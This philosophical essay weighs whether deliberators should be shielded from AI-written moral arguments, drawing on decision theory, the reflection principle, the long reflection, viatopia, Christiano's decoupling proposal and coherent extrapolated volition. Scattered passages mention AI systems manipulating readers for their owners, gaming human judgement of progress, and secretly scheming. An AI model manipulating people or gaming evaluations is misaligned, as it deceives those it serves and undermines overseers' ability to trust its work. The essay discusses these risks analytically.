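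The argument from moral progress extends the point to reform in general. A filter in 1780 that protected slave-owners from any argument that might permanently change their values would have blocked the testimony of enslaved people. Similar filters would have blocked the case for religious toleration and, later, for votes for women. Many people with the older values saw these reforms as moral decay. If such filters would have stopped reforms we are now grateful for, a filter that protects our current values might well stop the next one.

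One weakness of this argument is that we judge the reforms by values they gave us, so history would look like progress wherever it had led. The descendants of a society that had reasoned its way out of caring about strangers would be grateful too. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that the reformers discovered some of them, but anyone who denies moral facts needs another basis for calling the reforms improvements. The list of reforms also leaves out ideas that were as harmful as people feared, such as Nazism, which many Germans in 1930 rightly thought would corrupt their children.

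The history does support a narrower claim, that the horror of people with older values tells us little about whether a change is bad. If they are appalled by nine in ten reforms and by nine in ten corruptions, their reaction doesn't help us tell the two apart. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on present values to recognise danger. But the history doesn't show what share of value-changing arguments are good. The old reforms also came slowly. British campaigners founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament did not pass its act abolishing slavery until 1833, and slave-owners argued back throughout. An AI system could put a comparable argument to every member of a committee in one afternoon.

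### When free information is worth having

Decision theory seems to offer defenders of open exposure a proof. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had already reached this idea in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper.

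Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the conditions. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs. She updates by conditionalization, so after learning *p*, her probability for any claim *h* equals her earlier probability for *h* given *p*. "Free" means that looking takes nothing she values, including time and other opportunities. Looking also must not affect the events that determine how well her options turn out.

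Suppose a health minister must choose between two policies. Policy P, a new vaccine, is worth 10 if the vaccine works and nothing if it doesn't, and she thinks it 60% likely to work. Policy Q, an older treatment, is worth 4 either way. If she acts now she chooses P, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she can first learn whether the vaccine works, she will choose P when it does and Q when it doesn't. Her expected value is then

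0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6,

so the information is worth 1.6 to her.

Good's proof generalises this. Let Cr(*hp*) be her probability that *h* is true and that she will learn *p*, and let *a*(*h*) be the value of option *a* if *h* is true. Then

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(*hp*) *a*(*h*) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(*hp*) *a*(*h*).

On the left, she picks the best option separately for each thing she might learn, while on the right she picks one option to cover every case. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in the United States. If each state adopts the tax regime that gives its own residents the most income, total income is at least as high as under any single national regime, because each state could have chosen the national one.

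Both sides of the inequality use the same values, *a*(*h*). If a message changes what the minister values, she will maximise something else, and the left side will no longer describe her choices. Say the trial result arrives in a report that an AI system has written, along with a chapter of moral philosophy. There is a 30% chance that the chapter will change her values and lead her to choose a third policy, worth 0 by the values she holds today. The expected value of reading the report is now

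0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.32,

which is less than the 6 she gets by acting at once. If *q* is the chance of such a change, reading is worth 7.6(1 − *q*), and she breaks even when *q* is about 21%.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the stakes. If her new values would lead her to something worth −100 by her present ones, a 1.5% chance of that is enough to make reading a bad bet. A small risk is also enough when she already has a good safe option. If the older treatment were worth 9 and the third policy again worth 0, acting now would be worth 9 and learning first only 9.6, so she should refuse the report if the risk exceeded about 6%. People who can wait without much harm may be in this position.

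None of this refutes Good's theorem. The theorem assumes that reading the report has no downside, which is false if the minister regards a change in her values as a loss. If she doesn't, the theorem still assumes that her values stay fixed. But she can get the 7.6 without the risk by telling a deputy to read the trial result, order the vaccine if it works and order the older treatment if it doesn't. Ahmed and Salow argue that the sound advice close to Good's theorem is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing that. Someone else can do the looking for questions of fact, but this seldom works for moral arguments, because the minister can't write down in advance what to do if an essay shows that she has been wrong about what matters. Defenders of open exposure have a strong point here, since some of the most valuable arguments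 are useful only to people who let themselves be changed by them.

Good's guarantee can also fail when values stay fixed. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of sixty directions. A viewer can tell its position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so her evidence favours "even", which is wrong. Her evidence is equally misleading when the hand is at an even number. If she looks at the clock and is then offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, she will always buy the losing one. Philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way. But someone who finishes a forty-page argument may be in a similar position, knowing roughly but not exactly what it has established.

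Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Anyone who gives some weight to several moral theories, but can't say how much, probably has imprecise desires. So the people with the most to learn from moral argument may be the least able to rely on the theorem.

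### Whose values should do the counting

A defender of open exposure will object that the calculation assumes the minister's present values are right. The third policy is worth 0 only by those values, and reading the chapter might correct them. A slave-owner in 1780 would also have given abolition a 0.

The objection is fair, but judging by her later values also assumes the answer, since any successful brainwashing would then count as an improvement. A more neutral approach is to ask how likely the change is to be a correction. Suppose the third policy is really worth 10 if the change corrects her values and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g* be the probability that it is a correction. Reading is then worth 5.32 + 3*g*, which exceeds 6 when *g* is above about 23%. The true threshold may be lower, because this calculation still values acting now at 6 even where her present values are mistaken. On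 these invented numbers, if she thinks that one value-changing argument in three is an improvement, she should read the report. If a corrupted choice would be worth −100 instead of 0, however, she should be about 93% sure that the change would be a correction. The decisions that handoff plans postpone, such as what to do with the rest of the universe, look more like this second case.

Supporters and opponents of shielding can both accept this calculation. They disagree about *g*, which is how much a person should trust the self who has read the argument.

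### Trusting a future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which concerns how far people should defer to opinions they expect to hold later. If *P* is your present probability and *Pₜ* your probability at a later time, then

*P*(*A* given that *Pₜ*(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

Supposing that tomorrow morning you will be 80% confident of rain, you should be 80% confident of it now. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen defended a more general version, that your current opinion must lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold. If a forecaster announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although under his own procedures anything he could learn overnight would bring the figure below 20%, he should already know that his forecast is defective.

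Van Fraassen applies the same reasoning to values. A boy called Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for a block today and buys the marbles back next year for nine blocks. He agrees to both trades and ends up eight blocks poorer. The principle seems too strict for mere tastes, since a ten-year-old who knows that he will like wine at forty has no reason to like it now. It is more plausible for someone who thinks there is a right answer about what to value and expects to be closer to it later.

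People who favour shielding have to explain why they distrust opinions formed after exposure. Suppose a woman is 20% confident that nobody has obligations to future generations. She learns that among readers like her, an AI-written essay leaves half at 20% and moves the other half to 80%. Her expected confidence after reading is therefore 50%. If she trusts those later opinions, she should move to 50% now, before reading the essay. If she stays at 20%, she is treating at least some of the conversions as unreliable, and she needs a reason for doing so. One such reason would be that few of the arguments that persuade people are sound.

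In some cases a person clearly shouldn't defer to their future opinions. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen objected to van Fraassen's principle with examples of mind-altering drugs. If a drug will make you confident tomorrow that you can fly, that is no reason to believe it today. Van Fraassen replied that the principle covers only opinions you now recognise as genuinely your own, which excludes whatever you might say under hypnosis or torture. If you will still be in control of your thinking, integrity requires you to commit to changing your mind only for good reasons. In van Fraassen's joking example, scientists discover that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and one of them is about to develop the deficiency. The scientist should answer that, having been forewarned, he will take care not to mistake a new inclination for a considered view. If the deficiency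 is severe enough to prevent this, he should discount his later opinions as he would a drugged person's.

Deliberators should trust a future self who has changed through processes they now endorse, and discount one whose judgement has been disabled. It is hard to tell which kind of change an AI-written argument would produce. The reader thinks hard, weighs objections and feels entirely in control, as she would with a good argument. But if the argument came from a search for whatever would convince her, her sense of control is weak evidence that she is reasoning well. Van Fraassen relies on people to classify such cases themselves, which is hard here because insight is difficult to tell from manipulation.

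Someone who refuses to defer need not be irrational. The original argument for the principle was that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from anyone who violated it. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that this argument fails without dubious assumptions of infallibility, and that a person who violates the principle but updates by conditionalization faces no sure loss. Van Fraassen had already stopped relying on the betting argument by 1995.

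### Do better arguments win?

Open exposure would be easier to defend if better arguments reliably won in the end, because individual mistakes would then matter less. Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces, and listed movements for religious reform that the authorities had crushed before Luther. He thought the real advantage of truth is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. That takes centuries and requires people who are still able to recognise the truth, so it would not help a committee that made a permanent decision after ten years.

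Some theorems seem more encouraging. *Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, begins with a classic result that rational people who agree on what is possible, and who share their evidence, must eventually agree. The paper contrasts this with the September 2018 Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee whom Christine Blasey Ford had accused of sexual assault. Before the two testified, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe, while 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later only 22% were unsure, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

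People can diverge in this way without being irrational, because they interpret evidence through their beliefs about who is reliable. For example, Ana and Tom might both be 50% confident of a moral claim when an AI system argues for it. They agree that an honest system would argue for the true side 80% of the time and a manipulative one only 20% of the time, but Ana is 90% sure that the system is honest and Tom is only 20% sure. By the ordinary rules of probability, Ana should now be 74% confident of the claim and Tom 32%. Since moral claims can seldom be checked, they may never find out who was right about the system, and further arguments from it might not bring them closer together.

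Freeborn and colleagues also examined 3,051 discussions on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the rhetorical strategies in each reply. Of ten strategies, only conceding a point and showing empathy predicted a change of mind, with regression coefficients of 0.86 and 0.39. Logical reasoning and evidence, which shared a label, had a small negative coefficient (−0.16). These results count against the simple view that whoever brings more evidence wins, but they don't show that good reasoning backfires, because people checked only some of the labels and the analysis did not control for topic or reply length.

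The researchers interpret conceding a point as a legitimate aid to reasoning. Once two people agree on the assumptions they use to weigh evidence, more evidence is more likely to bring them together. In one discussion, someone preferred a well-paid but unpleasant job. A reply that began by agreeing that money matters up to a point changed that person's view, while one that opened by attacking their reasoning did not. But a persuader can use the same technique to argue for a false conclusion, and may change the reader's standards along the way.

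Mill granted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more sectarian. He expected the benefit to go to calmer and more disinterested bystanders who hear both sides. Such bystanders are present at a public debate, but not when an AI system talks privately with each member of a committee and concedes whatever that member already believes.

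## The case for protecting the conditions of deliberation

A committee could bring bystanders back into its deliberations without censoring any argument. It could decide to hear AI systems only in open session, with critics present, and to wait at least a month after a hearing before voting. Rules like these protect deliberators' time, safety and independence, and nobody has to judge in advance which arguments would corrupt their readers.

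### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill took this approach furthest with their proposal for a long reflection. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security*, proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of its potential "is low and stays low". It would then reflect on what it ultimately wants, and only then try to achieve it.

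*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill suggested how long such a period might last. In one, ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. In the other, the period lasts perhaps a million years. MacAskill compared the task to choosing a career, which deserves at least a few minutes' thought. If humanity might last a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

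In these early descriptions, the deliberators still have access to AI. MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for them, while people kept the final judgement about right and wrong. So people would have plenty of time, but might spend much of it reading the kind of text that worries Dai.

Replying to Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord said he had instead envisaged the long reflection happening before anyone builds superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. People would rely on narrower, safer tools, like Wikipedia and theorem provers. Ideally the process would last thousands of years and have no formal structure, because trying to formalise it could make people more likely to get stuck. Since nobody would have built a superhuman persuader, Ord's version would avoid much of the danger in AI-written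 philosophy without any rule about content.

In a passage that MichaelA includes, Lukas Gloor doubts that keeping options open helps plans of this kind as much as people suppose. Gloor argues that if careful, modest and altruistic people end up in control of the future, humanity will already have escaped most of the bad outcomes. Gloor worries more about irreversible events that happen before such people have any say. An argument that changed the deliberators for the worse could be such an event, because the plan depends on their still being careful and modest when they decide.

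### Viatopia

MacAskill's newer proposal, viatopia, is meant for a world that already has superintelligence, and it drops the requirement of a long wait. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. The deliberators in a viatopia can therefore still have a substantial chance of going badly wrong.

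MacAskill's provisional list of conditions begins with goods that would help a society whatever it was aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

It continues with conditions that help a society steer:

- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
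- cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values
- structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time
- making decisions in ways that help people realise what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

Nearly all of these conditions can be protected without restricting ideas. The exception is the condition that better arguments should win. Someone has to set rules for who speaks, for how long, and whether an AI system may rewrite a speech to suit each listener. To know whether those rules favour good arguments over merely persuasive ones, the rule-makers need a way to tell the two apart, as a censor would. Their job is easier than a censor's, because they can test the rules on questions whose answers people already know.

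In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expected some people not to reflect at all. Religious believers might not want to risk their faith, and future technology could let them block rival views or alter their own minds so that they never considered those views. Other people might reflect well but start from bad intuitions and reach the wrong conclusions. He therefore puts more hope in compromise than in everyone reaching the same view. If one group cares mostly about the Earth and another about filling distant galaxies with happy beings, they can make a deal that gives each nearly everything it wants.

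Spreading power among many groups also gives some protection against mistaken but persuasive arguments. If such an argument persuades one group, only that group's share of the future is lost. The protection fails if the same argument persuades every group. MacAskill's biggest worry about such arrangements is extortion, in which one group threatens to do something terrible unless the others give it what it demands.

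### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that humanity could not postpone irreversible change without transforming itself. Many small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, nobody decided to build cities around the car, but hundreds of millions of people bought cars, and cities changed to suit them. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

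He adds that people under such a regime would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto it and the reflection might continue forever. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* also quotes Felix Stocker, who similarly asks why people who had managed to run a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

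This part of the objection applies to any attempt to protect conditions while leaving values free, because conditions influence values too. People who grew up in a society organised around waiting would judge the wait by standards they had partly learned from that society, so their approval could be self-endorsing in the same way as a convert's.

Ord says that Hanson attacks a straw man. According to Ord, people would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until they knew that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. They could adopt some of these during the reflection, and ordinary life would go on changing.

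That answers the charge that a long reflection would freeze everything. But the passages of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes also mention genetic improvements to human biology as a step that might need to wait. A treaty might restrain the few organisations able to build a superintelligence, but restraining millions of parents who want healthier children would be much harder. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant similarly argues that it isn't realistic to fund Alzheimer's research and then forbid, for millennia, anything that extends life beyond 120 years.

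Another participant would permit changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on effort and coordination. If enough effort is allowed, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. A workable rule would have to limit how much effort a reversal may take, and people with different values will disagree about that limit.

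Another reply is that the alternatives are worse, such as AI systems that destroy humanity, or copied human minds that are gradually edited under economic pressure until they share few of our values. Hanson, who has written a book about an economy of copied minds, said he would prefer that economy without constraints to an eternal reflection. The same participant observed that most of human history was static and that people seem well adapted to this. That makes a long reflection look more feasible, but it also makes people more likely never to end it.

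The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* draws a more general conclusion from Hanson and Stocker. Measures against catastrophe often also close off moral options, so it may be a mistake to treat safety and reflection as successive stages. A world authority strong enough to guarantee safety would have settled a large political question before anyone had reflected on it.

### Competing through AI systems

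In 2021, Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition, so that people could get time to think without stopping the rest of the world. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. It pushes people towards whichever ideas spread best and whichever AI systems are available first. Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition enough to derail deliberation.

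He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could agree to pause their competition until they have worked out their disagreements, but they would have to halt even economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Or they could keep competing but make sure that this does not affect their conclusions. Without AI this works only to a limited extent, because even if they fight now and think later, years of fighting will have changed them both.

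Aligned AI could separate deliberation from competition more fully. Alice and Bob could each delegate to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe. Eventually their own efforts would make so little difference that they could stop thinking about the competition. Once Alice has a clearer sense of what she wants, she tells her systems how to use the influence they have gained. This works only if her AI can gain influence about as well as anyone else's before she tells it what the influence is for, and can shield her from the fallout from the competition in the meantime. If the AI systems that compete best have goals of their own, society's values may drift towards those goals.

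Meanwhile Alice and Bob would live fairly ordinary lives. Christiano expects technology to change the world at a disorienting speed, but he wants the people who decide its future "to be isolated from the incomprehensible" and to change themselves only gradually. He most trusts moral change that comes from many people talking, slowly refining their norms and raising new generations. He thinks the possibility of making a person much smarter is no reason to do it quickly. He had in mind ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he conceded in the comments that this might not be realistic.

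Isolation from the incomprehensible is partly a restriction on content. It would prevent Alice from reading a forty-page argument that only a superintelligence can follow. But the restriction depends on what she can understand, regardless of what the argument concludes, and it loosens as she grows.

Christiano also worries that decoupling deliberation from competition would remove a check on bad reasoning. In an idealised decoupling, people's resources do not depend on how well they think. A community whose bad habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions would therefore keep its full share of the future, when it would normally lose out to communities with more accurate views. Everyone else could only wait for it to "snap out of it". Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, similarly fears that restricting physical progress would undermine people's rationality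 and their capacity for moral progress.

Christiano suggests that deliberators look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and then ask whether they still endorse those choices. Societies could also keep some safer kinds of competition, such as states competing to be the best place to live.

### Persuasion

Christiano admits that persuasion fits neither category. Alice needs to talk to Bob, since he knows things she doesn't and sees mistakes she misses. Part of evaluating a view is also hearing a good argument for it from someone who believes it. But these conversations let Bob filter what he says, mislead her and play on her fears. This danger also gives each of them a reason to become smarter faster than the other, though both would have preferred to go slowly.

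He does not think intent alignment solves this. If Bob wants Alice to change her mind, his AI can manipulate her while being perfectly aligned with him.

Christiano offers partial remedies and expects the result to be messy. One is for Alice and Bob to split up and deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time. They might still deal with each other, but they could not really learn from each other. Another is to agree early not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such norms, or divide into communities with their own agreements. Christiano thinks people may need to do this early if they begin to suspect someone is manipulating the terms to gain power.

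Timing also matters because Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows who will end up more powerful. Once they know, the winner has less reason to promise anything. If they can't settle the details in time, Christiano suggests a minimal agreement, such as not finding out who has won until they have reached a fuller one.

If communities are separate and an argument transforms one of them, the others still contain people with the old standards, who can object as the convert's relative did. A single worldwide conversation could leave no such people. Separation also keeps Bob's manipulation from reaching Alice, but it leaves her alone with her own AI system, which can sincerely search for the future she would like best and still find one that she misjudges.

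The groups would also have to come back together, and good-faith negotiation would be very hard if either had decided to treat the other as an adversary while they were apart. Each group could share details of its history so that the other can check how it came to its views, or its members could join new communities built from sources that both sides trust. Christiano calls such approaches exotic. They would be difficult for the people who most need them. Suppose an argument that Bob's group has never read convinced Alice's group that only general principles deserve any weight. Bob's group can't understand the change without reading the argument, but reading it may stop them from being an independent check.

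Rules about persuasion also favour some ideas over others, even if the rules apply to every idea equally. A limit on advertising disadvantages people with money, and a ban on shouting matches disadvantages positions that are more persuasive when shouted. Christiano expects people who have such advantages in persuasion to resist decoupling and to use their advantages while they can.

### How much bad deliberation could cost

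In the comments on Christiano's proposal, Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value humanity would lose because people failed to deliberate correctly, for example by never recovering from a bad idea or by asking their AI systems to lock one in. Dai thought the loss would be "easily >50%". Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. A society with everything else on MacAskill's list would still fall below the threshold for a viatopia if it lost more than 50%, but would be well above it if it lost about 20%.

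These guesses differ mainly because Dai and Christiano disagree about whether people recover. Dai suspects that competition explains most of the progress people have made in reasoning. The norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become richer. Without such pressure, norms of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people use beliefs partly to signal things about themselves. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of widespread permanent backsliding.

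Dai pointed to severe backsliding at the time, but did not claim direct evidence of permanence, which nobody could have yet. Several people close to Dai had become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and Dai could not talk them out of it. Such cases show that intelligent people can resist a friend's arguments for months. They are much weaker evidence about a process that lasts for generations, in which the people who hold a belief die and their children grow up among others who reject it.

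On Christiano's numbers, competitive discipline might prevent about half of the easy failures, so removing it could mean a loss of around five percentage points. He thinks the main cause of the easy failures is the ability to lock in a poor view, and he would consider restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI makes possible. A fifty-year ban on making one's present values permanent, for example, could apply to everyone without requiring an official to judge anyone's values. The ban would leave people able to return to their earlier views, but it wouldn't help someone whose standards had changed so much that she would never do so.

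Despite his lower estimate, Christiano rated bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

### How much time would help

Christiano estimated that each year's delay in settling space reduces the future's value by about a billionth. At that rate, a thousand-year delay would reduce it by about a millionth, far less than a 20% loss from bad deliberation. The estimate leaves out people alive today who might die of diseases that faster progress would have cured, and MacAskill accepts that this makes for very rough trade-offs.

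MacAskill and Dai disagree about how much extra time would achieve. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai thought that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, humanity would probably fail to reduce at least one of the AI risks other than takeover to an acceptable level. MacAskill argued that the benefit of prolonging an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, grows at most with the logarithm of its length. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds the same benefit, so going from six months to a year would help as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. He suspects that returns diminish even faster, because more time doesn't help once a problem is completely solved, and because even a short delay keeps people from being taken by surprise.

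Dai said the argument for a long pause did not depend on the shape of this curve, but gave reasons why later years might be worth more than MacAskill thinks. A longer pause would give people time to enhance human intelligence, and each new cohort could speed up the work. Humanity might also cross a threshold at which it understands enough to make good decisions about AI, and the last bit of effort before that threshold would be extremely valuable. Dai's other reason is that several problems may all have to be solved for the future to go well. Let the chance of solving any one of them after *x* years be

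f(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10),

so that the chance of failure starts at a half and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving them all is f⁴.

| Years | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

For a single problem, the second decade adds half as much to the chance of success as the first. For all four problems together, the second decade adds slightly more than the first, 0.27 compared with 0.25, and returns diminish only after that. With *n* equally hard problems, the chance of solving them all rises fastest when the chance of solving each has reached 1 − 1/*n*, so the most valuable years come later when there are more problems.

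On Dai's curve, going from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four problems by only about one percentage point, while the second decade raises it by 27. But this assumes that each problem's chance of failure takes ten years to halve. If AI systems cut the halving time to five weeks, the chance of solving all four would reach 94% within six months, and the second decade would add almost nothing. So the shape of the curve matters less than whether AI can speed up work on these particular problems.

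MacAskill thinks it can, and wants people to prepare AI systems for such work in advance. Dai replied that this could backfire badly, because only human judgement can measure progress on these problems, and AI systems may learn to game that judgement. Dickens fears they would do the same with philosophers' grades. If they did, a short reflection could look finished when it wasn't.

The two also differ on when to slow down. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours slowing AI development around the time AI systems can automate AI research, because people could then get help from those systems and study the last generation before the most dangerous ones. He thinks a ban on new training runs now would be counterproductive, because less scrupulous companies would catch up with the leaders, and developers could stockpile computing power, which would make progress even faster if someone broke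 the ban.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai questions whether time is what people mainly lack. People are bad at philosophy, poor judges of how bad they are, and easy to manipulate with plausible-sounding arguments, and they don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix this. Dai hopes humanity can continue the slow and rather mysterious progress it has made on these flaws, as long as nobody gains the power to derail it permanently. But Dai expects no real security until this process is mostly finished, because in its early stages people might lock in a mistake or stop too soon out of overconfidence.

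Ord agreed with much of this and regards the correction as part of the long reflection. He is more optimistic because of humanity's progress over the last three thousand years, often under very difficult conditions. He grants that there may be traps, but expects them to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them. This is plausible for the world Ord has in mind, where nobody has built superintelligence and new moral ideas spread at the speed of human conversation. In a viatopia, AI systems might produce thousands of years' worth of argument in a few months, leaving people only those months to notice a trap.

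## The case for letting AI systems deliberate for us

On the fourth view, people should avoid such traps by leaving the philosophy to capable AI systems, which would also act on the results. If that works, it matters much less that an argument can corrupt a human reader, because no human has to judge the argument.

### Extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this can see that giving Fred box A won't help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his "volition", which is box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

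Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In principle, the calculation approximates the result of giving a person new knowledge, letting her think for a year or letting her grow up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. The system would first work out what kind of AI, if any, people would want in its place, and he hoped that people would eventually be wise enough to decide by direct vote.

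Yudkowsky also wanted the system not to argue with humanity or even display its reasoning. He guessed that doing so "would hurt us", because people should invent their own philosophies. His proposal is therefore also a form of shielding, in which a machine does the reflecting and nobody can read its reasoning or object to it. As a check, he considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But he recognized that an American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been horrified, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

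The extrapolated people would still encounter arguments, so a bad argument could corrupt them too. Yudkowsky suggested two measures relevant to this risk. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The greater either one is, the more cautious the system should be, especially about doing things as opposed to preventing them. For example, if our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Yudkowsky was unsure whether such rules belonged in the first version of the system.

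The system might run 1,000 models of Fred, each of which meets the same arguments in a different order. If 600 end up with one moral theory and 400 with another, the spread is large and the system should leave the question open. But if a flawed argument persuades Fred in whatever order he meets it, all 1,000 models will accept it, and the spread won't reveal the error. Distance might give some warning, since the present Fred would find the conclusion strange, but he would find many good conclusions strange too.

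Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as suitable only for someone extremely confident they can align an AI on complicated targets. Redwood Research considers it substantially worse, by default, than using AI to keep options open while humans can still correct the system.

### Virtue, competence and speed

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could make better decisions than people. They could be more virtuous, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution had none. They could be more competent at hard problems, such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them on competition. They could also be faster, and some threats may need a response before any human could decide on one.

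Many people who accept this would still want the AI systems to act on current human values. Bentham's Bulldog wants systems whose values change as they reflect, mainly because almost all past societies did things that now seem appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. An AI that preserved 21st-century values would preserve their mistakes, perhaps including indifference to the suffering of wild animals or digital minds.

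Another reason is that a future that is nearly right may lose most of its value. Bentham's Bulldog compares two theories of population ethics. Totalism says that the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories say that an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some level *c*. If *wᵢ* is the welfare of person *i*, the two theories measure value as

Σ *wᵢ* and Σ (*wᵢ* − *c*).

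Totalism ranks a world of a billion people with a welfare of 1 each above a world of ten million people with a welfare of 50 each, because total welfare is 1,000 million in the first and 500 million in the second. If the critical level *c* is 5, the critical-level theory values the first world at minus 4,000 million and the second at 450 million. So an AI that successfully created the best world according to one theory could create a terrible one according to the other.

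If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that AI systems look for a compromise between moral theories, as if in a parliament. Each theory would get seats in proportion to the share of humans who would hold it after ideal reflection. If half would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats. To allocate the seats, an AI would have to predict how people would respond to arguments, which raises the problem of the 1,000 Freds again.

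Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal world, and that a world in which nobody optimises for moral values would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The last of these worlds would therefore have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. If so, even a small chance of an optimal world would justify handoff, provided that failed handoffs did little harm.

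But the population example shows that they could do a great deal of harm. Let *p* be the chance that a handoff produces the optimal world, and suppose that a failure is worth −*x* on average. Handoff is better than an unguided world worth 1 if

100*p* − (1 − *p*)*x* > 1.

If *p* is 60%, handoff is better as long as *x* is below about 147. If *p* is 10%, *x* has to be below 10. A determined AI with the wrong moral theory might do much worse than that.

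The comparison also leaves out the option of handing off later. Christiano estimates that even a very long delay would lose little value, so waiting for a slightly better chance of success would be worthwhile if people could wait safely. Bentham's Bulldog says the essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when, but worries that efforts to prevent handoff in the short term make it less likely ever to happen.

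The essay does set conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

- strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming
- skill at philosophy and a real interest in finding moral truths
- willingness to keep revising their values instead of locking them in
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions they are to make
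- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, followed by a period in which humans make the major decisions in consultation with AI

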